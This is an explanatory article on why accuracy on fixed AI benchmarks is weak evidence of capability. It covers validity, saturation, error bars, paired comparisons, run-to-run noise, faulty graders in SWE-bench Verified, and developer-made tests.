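# Fixed-Benchmark Accuracy as a Measure of AI Capability, and Benchmarks That Favour Their Makers

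## What a benchmark score is and what people infer from it

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. Most benchmarks are static, which means that the tasks, or items, stay the same after publication. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items that a system gets right. AI companies publish these scores when they release a new model (the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT). Regulators have begun to use benchmarks too. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models carry systemic risk (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*).

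Critics of this practice say that a single accuracy figure on a fixed set of items is weak evidence of what a system can do, because many things besides ability can change it. They also say that a system's builder can invent or choose a test and then optimise the system for it. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings and found both complaints, in the form of doubts about construct validity (how well a test measures the ability people say it measures) and evidence of gaming in a field where commercial competition rewards the top score.

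### The parts of a benchmark

FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, is a small set of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains and runs the benchmark. The details below come from Epoch AI's page on the current version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

| Part | What it is | In FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The questions or tasks | 43 problems, some of which would take a specialist days |
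| Answer key or grader | The stored answers, or the program or person that decides whether an output is correct | The system submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and Epoch AI checks the answer |
| Metric | The rule that turns marks into a number | 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong or missing one |
| Harness | The software around the model during the test: prompts, tools, memory and limits | A fixed prompt, a tool for running Python code, and a cap of one million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) |
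| Public and private splits | Items that anyone can read, and items that the organisers keep back | 2 public problems and 41 private ones; the published scores come from the private ones |
| Leaderboard | The public ranking of systems by score | Epoch AI's website |

Benchmarks differ in how they check answers. A multiple-choice test needs only a list of correct letters, while a programming test may run the submitted code to see whether it works. Older machine learning benchmarks also included a training set that every competitor used. Makers of language models choose their own training data, so two systems on the same leaderboard may have learned from very different material.

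### What "80%" means

A benchmark might consist of 500 programming tasks. Each task is a bug report from a real software project, and the grader runs the project's own tests after the system has changed the code. Task *i* gets the mark *c*ᵢ = 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Accuracy is (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₅₀₀) / 500, so a system that solves 400 tasks scores 80%.

The number means that one version of one system, in one harness, on one occasion, produced output that the grader accepted on 400 of these 500 items. It does not mean that the system can do 80% of programming, or that it has an 80% chance of fixing the next bug. A trivial fix counts as much as a hard one. The number also doesn't show which items the system solved, and these can change from run to run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* newsletter post describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on an earlier version of the test.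 Each run solved six of the 48 problems, and together they solved eight.

Even when a score is given as a percentage, readers need to check what 100% means. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts performance on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, at about 60% in 2024 and close to 100% in 2025, on a scale where 100% means parity with a human baseline. The report's timeline gives an unscaled score of about 76% for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025.

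*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues that a score at best measures performance relative to one dataset and one problem. Predicting performance on new items of the same kind requires three further conditions: the test items must be independent of the system (nobody trained it on them, for instance), they must be independent random draws from a single source, and there must be enough of them. If all three hold, the 80% is a fair estimate of how the system would do on further bug reports from that source, but it doesn't cover other kinds of programming work.

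### From a score to a claim about ability

A buyer or a legislator wants to know whether a system can do software engineering, and rarely cares about the 500 specific bug reports it was tested on. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the step from the test result to the broader conclusion as *M* ∧ *A* → *I*, meaning that the measurement *M* yields the inference *I* only together with assumptions *A*. In the software case, *A* contains at least the following:

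1. The items represent the ability. Engineers also decide what to build, design systems and maintain them for years, and 500 bug reports sample little of that. Success in a neighbouring field is a poor substitute. Epoch AI's *AI in math* page reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on the organisation's index of mathematics benchmarks in September 2026 while trailing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its index of software engineering benchmarks.

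2. The answer key is right. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a revision of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and audits of SWE-bench Verified turned up tests that reject working solutions.

3. The setup is fair. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a test of acting in unfamiliar game-like environments. In the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. In a harness that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next it scored 99.9%. Either setup is defensible, but a rival's score from the first does not belong beside a score from the second.

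4. The items were new to the system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch announcement, reports 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have met those flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. There the model scored 39%. Some of the drop may come from harder items, and the two scores alone cannot settle how much.

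5. Nobody picked the number from many. A developer who tries twenty configurations and publishes the best one publishes some luck along with the ability. Milder forms are routine: a note under OpenAI's results table explains that each figure is the maximum over the model's effort settings.

6. Nobody shaped the test around the system. OpenAI printed rivals' scores on three in-house tests of professional and coding work, and GPT-6 Astra came first on all three. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test from outside the company, it scored 57.2% against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. This proves no rigging, since a company naturally writes tests for the work it has been trying to improve, but that habit alone is enough to tilt a comparison.

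When these assumptions fail, the score can be too low or too high. An incorrect answer key or a restrictive test harness usually lowers it, while questions the model has seen before, selective reporting and a test tailored to the model raise it. Subtracting the same number of points from every published score therefore would not make the results reliable.

### Why the field relies on fixed tests

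Static benchmarks are popular despite the many assumptions needed to interpret their scores, partly because they are cheaper than the alternatives. Once the items and the grader exist, a developer can run the test every week during training without hiring examiners. The computing power can still be expensive. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on it for one high score on an earlier ARC-AGI test. Static benchmarks are also repeatable, because anyone with the items and the harness can run the test again, and their results are comparable, because every system faces the same questions.

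The first sponsors of benchmarks wanted results they could compare. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose research the United States defence research agency DARPA supported, asked a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. Promises on that scale went unmet for years, funding shrank, and DARPA's staff had no good way to tell whether anyone had made progress. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that the agency responded in the late 1980s with the Common Task Framework, which set a concrete problem, provided public data for building systems, and scored those systems on data their builders had not seen.

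*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) set the rules for a speech recognition test of two contractors, Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN. Pallett worked at the National Bureau of Standards, a government body that had no system in the test. In the last week of February, the contractors received recordings from which each had to process 100 specified sentences. A sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word right. Sentences that a system failed to parse still counted towards the total, so a contractor could not raise its percentage by skipping hard ones. The rules also forbade contractors to tune their systems on the test material.

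That last rule was not fully kept even when shared tests began. Pallett let contractors reuse the test sentences to compare grammars, algorithms and system designs, and conceded that using them so extensively amounted to training on them. Both contractors already had the full list of 2,200 sentences from which the test was drawn, and some grammars had been fitted to it.

The format spread anyway. David Aha, then a graduate student, made a collection of datasets publicly available online, and ranking algorithms by their results on a common test set became the norm, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). The most famous result came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with a yearly competition from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 AlexNet, an eight-layer neural network, beat the other entries by a wide margin. Easier pictures could not explain the margin,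 because all the entries were in the same contest. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats AlexNet's result as the widely accepted starting point of the shift to deep learning, the many-layered networks behind today's systems. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist with a new book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), and has tried to explain why they drove progress despite their flaws.

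### Saturation

A static benchmark also becomes less useful as systems improve. It is saturated when the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a saturation index. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap that chance alone could plausibly produce on a test of that size. If the result is *R*, the index is exp(−*R*²), which is close to 1 when the leaders are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are well apart. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more. That count is uncertain because it depends on how heavily the formula weights the number of items. Under other weightings, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, although their order from most to least saturated was much more stable.

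AI models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath Tier 4 to solving almost all of it in fourteen months. In July 2025, Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported a best score of 6.3%, or three of 48 problems, and zero for most leading models. GPT-5 Pro then reached 13%. GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19% to 31% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, OpenAI announced a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, or 40 of the 41 private problems.

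The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. In the June 2026 revision, Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 more. These changes cannot account for the rise in scores. Even with credit for all 19 faulty problems in addition to the three it solved, the July 2025 leader would have scored 22 of 48, or 46%. There is also evidence of progress from outside the test. Along with the score, OpenAI published a proof, found with GPT-6 Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other. The best earlier bound was 240, so the model could not have memorised the new result from an answer key.

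So the rise was real, but Tier 4 can now show little difference between the leading systems. A system better than GPT-6 Astra could solve at most one more problem, and LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* page, which tracks Epoch AI's data, already lists a later model at 100%. The test still separates lower-scoring systems. The five scores in OpenAI's announcement range from 73.2% to 97.6% and give a saturation index of about 0.18, which Akhtar and colleagues would class as low.

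A harder test showed how much room there was beyond it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Unlike Tier 4, the test requires the system to write a proof or disproof that a computer can check, on a budget of 300 dollars per problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models in the first run solved none.

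## Whether the test items represent the ability named

A system that solves nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 can do a lot of mathematics. People often want to make broader claims, such as that the system reasons mathematically, but nobody can observe that ability directly. Psychologists call such a quality a construct. They have faced the same difficulty in measuring intelligence for over a century, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their methods.

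*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school pupils, to show that validity depends on what someone infers from a test. Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 olympiad problems. That score supports fairly well the claim that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but it supports poorly the claim that the system has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The paper takes this view of validity from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

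### The evidence for "this model reasons mathematically"

Content validity is the degree to which a test's items cover the ability it is meant to measure. To show that a benchmark of mathematical reasoning has it, the makers would have to write down what mathematical reasoning consists of and check that the items cover all of it. Popular tests can have gaps that are easy to overlook. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that AI developers often use as a benchmark. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problem setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore doesn't predict how well a language model will handle larger numbers.

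Criterion validity is the degree to which scores agree with an observable measure that people already trust, such as marks on a university examination. If systems with higher olympiad scores also get more textbook questions right, the olympiad score has criterion validity for predicting performance on textbook questions. This evidence can be enough for a practical decision. A university choosing a tutoring system could rely on the correlation even if mathematicians never agreed on what mathematical reasoning is.

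Construct validity also requires the score to reflect the ability and little else. Scores on a test of mathematical reasoning should correlate with scores on other such tests (convergent validity) and less with scores on tests of other abilities, such as memory or verbal fluency (discriminant validity). Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of MATH, a set of competition problems. A model that scores above average on MATH should also do so on FrontierMath. But if MATH scores predict results on geography trivia just as well, there is no reason to attribute them to a specifically mathematical ability.

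Broader claims need more of this evidence. AI companies have presented scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice test written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that GPQA directly measures how well a model answers such questions, so a claim about that needs only good coverage and some assurance that the result holds in other settings. A claim about reasoning also needs evidence about the construct. Psychologists would start from an account of how abilities relate to one another and to observable behaviour, but nobody has yet produced one for AI systems.

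### Whether a finite set can stand for a general ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset could pass these tests if the ability is general enough. The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, but its rooms follow no system and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

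The argument starts from what people mean by a general ability. Someone who understands a language, for example, can use it in any task that involves the language. But a dataset is a finite list of items that particular people chose at a particular time. For the list to represent the ability, its makers would need a principled way to choose items, such as a theory of what understanding consists of. Raji and colleagues examined how the makers of two famous benchmarks chose their items.

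The makers of GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks meant to test general language understanding, gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether existing systems still had room to improve. The final set did not properly test negation or how context changes what a sentence means. ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, an English word database that other researchers had built for other purposes. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

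Raji and colleagues argue that adding items would not solve the problem, because a larger collection still reflects its collectors' choices and knowledge of the world is open-ended. They recommend that benchmarks measure concrete tasks in a stated context. To learn about broader abilities, they suggest other methods, such as studying a system's errors or writing tests that probe one skill at a time.

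There is strong evidence that the items in GLUE and ImageNet were selected carelessly, but it doesn't show that good selection is impossible. Pollsters can learn about millions of voters from a thousand interviews because they know which population they are sampling. A company could likewise draw a random sample of its own bug reports. To sample "language understanding" in the same way, someone would have to define the population of tasks it includes, and so far nobody has. Even a poorly chosen sample could be informative, though, if systems that do well on one kind of task reliably do well on others.

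### Skill that a developer can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, raises an objection that would apply even to a test with perfect coverage. When a person plays chess well, people infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. The same inference may not hold for a machine, because its engineers can supply more training data or build the knowledge in, as IBM's did with Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

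Chollet's extreme case is a program that looks up moves in a table of game situations, each stored with the right move. When a situation isn't in the table, the program makes the move stored for the most similar one. With enough entries, it could master any video game for which its developers can generate unlimited examples, but it would never get better at handling something truly new. A second system might reach the same score after an hour of practice. The two would perform very differently on the next game, but nobody could tell that from the score alone.

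Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains, over a range of tasks, from a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. A test of intelligence in this sense has to control for that knowledge and experience, and for how different the test tasks are from what the system has already seen. Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC for this purpose, and ARC-AGI-3 is a later test in the same series.

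OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, illustrates the problem. After the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, it beat top human players in a restricted version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want a system to do a known task well. The objection matters when they expect it to handle tasks its developers did not prepare it for. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions Chollet's definition itself. It grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

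In 2019 Chollet also judged that deep learning models were much like lookup tables. GPT-6 Astra's new result on prime numbers shows that this description does not fit current systems. But the point about evidence still holds, because an accuracy figure doesn't show how much data and engineering went into it.

### What benchmark makers offer as evidence

Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark developers supply evidence of validity. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened these down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

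One reviewer coded each paper on a fixed list of questions about the ability, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. A second reviewer independently read 46 of the papers. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

About 22% of the papers did not define what they were measuring. Of the papers that defined it, 48% used a definition that experts dispute or that has no clear meaning, so only about 41% of all the papers gave a widely accepted definition. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

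Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the ability, and say what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure that ability alone, for example by checking whether a strict answer format is what trips models up.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of relevant tasks.
4. Explain the limits of any data taken from older tests.
5. Prepare for contamination, the presence of test items or answers in training data, by checking for it and keeping some items back.
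6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability.

Bean and colleagues applied their checklist to GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic word problems. GSM8K's makers had defined the task well and written new items, but they had not kept a private set or published an analysis of errors. Bean and colleagues judged the benchmark a generally valid test of school mathematics but a weaker basis for claims about logical reasoning.

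A benchmark with no definition of the ability it tests may still be good, but its makers haven't shown that it is. The review also leaves out the in-house tests that AI companies report in their launch announcements, because it covers only conference papers.

### Equal scores, opposite strengths

When a benchmark tests several abilities, a system's accuracy depends on the share of items that test each one. The two systems in this table are invented. System A reasons well but knows little, and System B is the reverse.

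| Test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items that need long reasoning and little knowledge | 45 correct (90%) | 15 correct (30%) |
| 50 items that need specialist knowledge and little reasoning | 15 correct (30%) | 45 correct (90%) |
| All 100 items | 60% | 60% |
| A new test with 80 reasoning items and 20 knowledge items | 78% | 42% |

The systems tie on the original test, and A wins easily on the new one, although neither system has changed. The result therefore depends on the mixture of items the test's maker chooses.

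*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method that recovers a model's separate strengths. It rates every item on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two record how unusual the item is and how long it would take a person. A puzzle about what one character falsely believes might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

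GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, following written instructions with worked examples. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

To measure one ability, the researchers take the items on which that ability's demand is at least as high as every other demand. They group these items by level and plot the system's success rate at each level. A falling S-shaped curve then gives the chance of success at demand *d*:

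P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp[*k*(*d* − *θ*)])

Here *k* sets how steeply success falls, and *θ* is the system's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. In the preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science and an accuracy of 62% on the relevant items. Adding many copies of the hardest items to the test would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but would not change its success rate at each level or its ability score of 4.3.

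These profiles can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. One small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH. People have described all four as tests of reasoning. The hard OlymMATH items require far more reasoning than GSM8K. GPQA requires less reasoning than even the easy OlymMATH items, but it also needs knowledge of natural and applied science, which lowered the model's score.

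In a blog post, the ADeLe Team used the ratings to compare the abilities that 14 benchmarks were claimed by their makers to test with those they measured. The overlap was highest, at 40%, for a science test called SciBench, and was zero for nine of the 14. This standard is strict, because a benchmark counts as measuring an ability only if its items cover the range of difficulty.

ADeLe's own validity rests partly on how well it predicts success on unseen tasks. Given one item from such tasks that a system solved and one that it failed, the predictor rated the solved item as more likely to be solved between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 50% for guessing. The 15 systems in the study are now old, and the newest are OpenAI's o1 and models of similar age. The researchers also chose the 18 scales themselves, and a different list would produce different profiles.

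### Whether one number can track a general ability

Results on different benchmarks correlate strongly, which is a good defence of simple scores against much of this criticism. If a system that does well on one test nearly always does well on others, its score on even an oddly chosen set of items is some evidence of how well it does on tasks outside that set. Psychologists found the same pattern in people's test results and named the common factor *g*, for general intelligence.

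Kearns reviews the earlier evidence from language models. Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between pairs of tasks across 29 models, where 1 means perfect agreement. Ilić and Gignac found 0.73 across 591 models, and one factor, which they called artificial general ability, accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. Kearns then collected the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark and found an average correlation of 0.64.

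Kearns suspected that the general factor was really model size, meaning the number of adjustable values in the network, because larger models do better at almost everything. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement but not most of it.

A further analysis, by Kearns, used a factor model, **x** = **Lf** + **e**, where **x** is the list of one model's test scores and **f** is a shorter list of hidden abilities. **L** gives how strongly each score depends on each ability, and **e** is the error specific to each test. In the basic version, a single general factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. Kearns's preferred version added model size and replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped one. It produced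 three factors, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%, instead of one dominant factor. Kearns concluded that the general factor had been a proxy for model size.

Kearns's own results do not support that conclusion. A version with the S-shaped relation but without model size gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of curve broke up the dominant factor, not the addition of size. All three new factors also rose with model size, so they probably rise together, and a general ability could still underlie them.

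Kearns tested this more directly by leaving out each group of puzzles in turn and predicting the top fifth of its scores. The average squared error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using an existing method that summarises the other test scores, and 1.16 using the new model. The new model's advantage over the existing method was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one group of puzzles. But the new model predicted better than size alone on all 19 groups, so scores on other tests do help predict scores on an unfamiliar one, at least among multiple-choice puzzles from the same benchmark.

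This agreement between tests partly answers Raji and colleagues, but it also weakens the claim that a mathematics benchmark measures mathematics in particular. The more closely scores on different tests agree, the less reason there is to think any of them measures a separate ability.

Combined indices make use of the agreement among benchmarks. In late 2025 Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies item response theory, a method from educational testing, to many models and benchmarks. The method uses a single table of results to estimate both how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is, which puts all the models on one scale.

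The ADeLe Team, who offer a rival method, object that this scale shifts whenever someone adds models or benchmarks. They also note that methods of this kind look for differences between models, so they will miss an ability that all current models have or all lack. The shifting scale matters more for comparisons over several years than for a ranking on a given day, but the choice of benchmarks matters for both. Combining tests cancels errors that vary from one test to the next, but a bias that most of the tests share remains in the index. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which found two underlying abilities, drew mostly on tests of reasoning and mathematics, according to the ADeLe Team.

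A general factor is also least useful for choosing among the best systems, which is where buyers most want help. Kearns's sample included models with under a billion parameters and models with more than 140 billion, and across such a range the strong models beat the weak ones at nearly everything. The leading systems are much closer in ability, so their particular strengths can decide how they rank. For example, a single combined score would not show that GPT-6 Astra did better against its rivals in mathematics than in software engineering, which matters to someone looking for a programming assistant.

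## Sampling error, faulty answer keys and test settings

Chance, mistakes in the answer key and the settings of a test can each change a score by more than the gap between two leading systems. The effect of chance is the easiest to calculate.

### Sampling error

The 500 bug reports in a programming benchmark are a sample of the many that its makers could have used. On a different 500, the same system would have got a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, handles this the way other experimental sciences do. Miller treats the items as random draws from a very large pool and asks how far the score is likely to be from the system's accuracy on the whole pool. The usual measure of that distance is the standard error. When every item is simply right or wrong, it is

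SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of items. For a score of 80% on 500 items, this gives √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, so 80% on this test is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, because *n* is under a square root. Scores on small tests are therefore imprecise. A score of 80% on the 41 private problems of FrontierMath Tier 4 would have a standard error of 6.2 points. Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a version of GPQA, with several prompts and settings. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but that spread was not statistically significant.

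The formula also assumes that the items are independent of one another, which they often aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A system that misreads one passage may get every question about it wrong, so the extra questions add less information than their number suggests. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*))

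Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the marks on two different questions about the same passage, *s̄* is the average mark, and the sum runs over all such pairs, counted in both orders. If answers about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. On results from Anthropic's models, the correction raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which puts the same 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. The tasks in SWE-bench come from just 12 software projects, so the simple formula may also give too small an error there.

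Many published scores have no error bars, and the error bars that are published may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical testing software are 40 to 60% too small. The correct standard errors would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

### Comparing two systems on the same items

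Most people who look at a leaderboard want to know which of two systems is better. Suppose System A solves 400 of the 500 tasks and System B solves 390, so A leads by 2 percentage points. If they had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be 2.6 points, and the lead would be very weak evidence that A is better.

But A and B faced the same tasks. Part of each system's error comes from how hard the chosen tasks happened to be, and that affects both systems in much the same way. A paired comparison removes this shared part by looking at the difference between the systems on each item. Suppose the results were as follows:

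| | B solves it | B fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **A solves it** | 370 | 30 |
| **A fails it** | 20 | 80 |

Only the 30 tasks that A alone solved and the 20 that B alone solved help to tell the two apart. With *b* = 30 and *c* = 20, the standard error of the lead is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(50 − 0.2) / 500 = 0.014

or 1.4 points. This is a good deal smaller than 2.6, but the 95% range for A's true lead still runs from −0.8 to +4.8 points. Tossing a fair coin 50 times gives a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 about one time in five. So the test doesn't settle which system is better, and it doesn't show that they are equal either, since A could really be ahead by more than 4 points.

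Miller recommends working out before running a test whether it has enough items to detect the difference being measured. If A and B kept disagreeing at the same rates, the 2-point lead would need a test of about 960 items to reach the usual 95% threshold. An evaluator who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size would need about 2,000 items.

Anyone can do the unpaired calculation from two published scores, but the paired one requires the results for each item or a summary of them. Miller therefore asks developers to publish the difference between two models' scores and its standard error alongside the scores. He shows why with an invented example, in which a model called Galleon scores 2.5 points higher than one called Dreadnought on MATH, but 3.1 points lower on HumanEval, a programming test, and 2.7 points lower on MGSM. A buyer who counted wins would choose Dreadnought,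 but only Galleon's lead on MATH is statistically significant. MATH has 5,000 questions, while HumanEval has only 164 and MGSM only 250 distinct ones.

### Repeated runs

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so its score on the same items changes from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures (the setting that controls how random the word choice is). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

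The runs varied just as much at a temperature of 0, where a model should always pick the most likely word and so give the same answer every time. The computers that run these models round numbers and group requests in slightly different ways, which occasionally changes a word. In a long task, one different word near the start can lead the model to a different way of fixing the bug.

Developers often run a test once and report the result. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that an improvement of 2 or 3 points between two single runs may be only noise, and their standard deviations support this. If single runs of one unchanged system have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points.

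Results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than the total score does. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time. Someone who plans to let a system work unsupervised would care more about the 15.5% than the 34.4%. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a different programming test. Five runs of GLM-5.1 gave nearly the same overall score, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

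Averaging several runs reduces the noise in a model's answers, but it can't make up for having too few items. Miller works through a case in which the model's chances of solving different items are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two attempts at each item cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items.

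Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor shortcut because it changes the system under test. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature but 20.4% at 0.

### Faulty answer keys and graders

More items and more runs reduce random error, but they don't correct a grader that makes the same mistake every time. Programming benchmarks are especially prone to this kind of error. SWE-bench takes its tasks from problems that the developers of open-source projects have already fixed, and it grades a system with the developers' own tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The system receives the code and a description of the problem, but not the tests. Because the developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, another correct fix may not pass them.

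OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to exclude such tasks. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of the 500. OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected 138 tasks that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

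They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of all the tasks, the tests required details of the solution that were not in the task description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

One faulty task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Programmers can add notes to their code about what type of data a function expects, such as text or a number. The task is to make pylint's diagram maker read those notes. Pylint's developers did this partly with a new function named `get_annotation`, and their tests begin by loading a function of that name. A system that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests check whether the diagrams are right.

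Another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, has the opposite problem. The original developers fixed three bugs in one function at once, and their tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. OpenAI's models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

The figure of 59.4% applies only to 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because its model found them hard, so it is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 faulty tasks, which means that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. A system that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tasks may have accounted for most of the remaining gap to 100%. A system could still score above 83.6% if it guessed the hidden requirements or had seen the published fixes in its training data, and OpenAI found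 signs of such contamination in all the leading models it checked.

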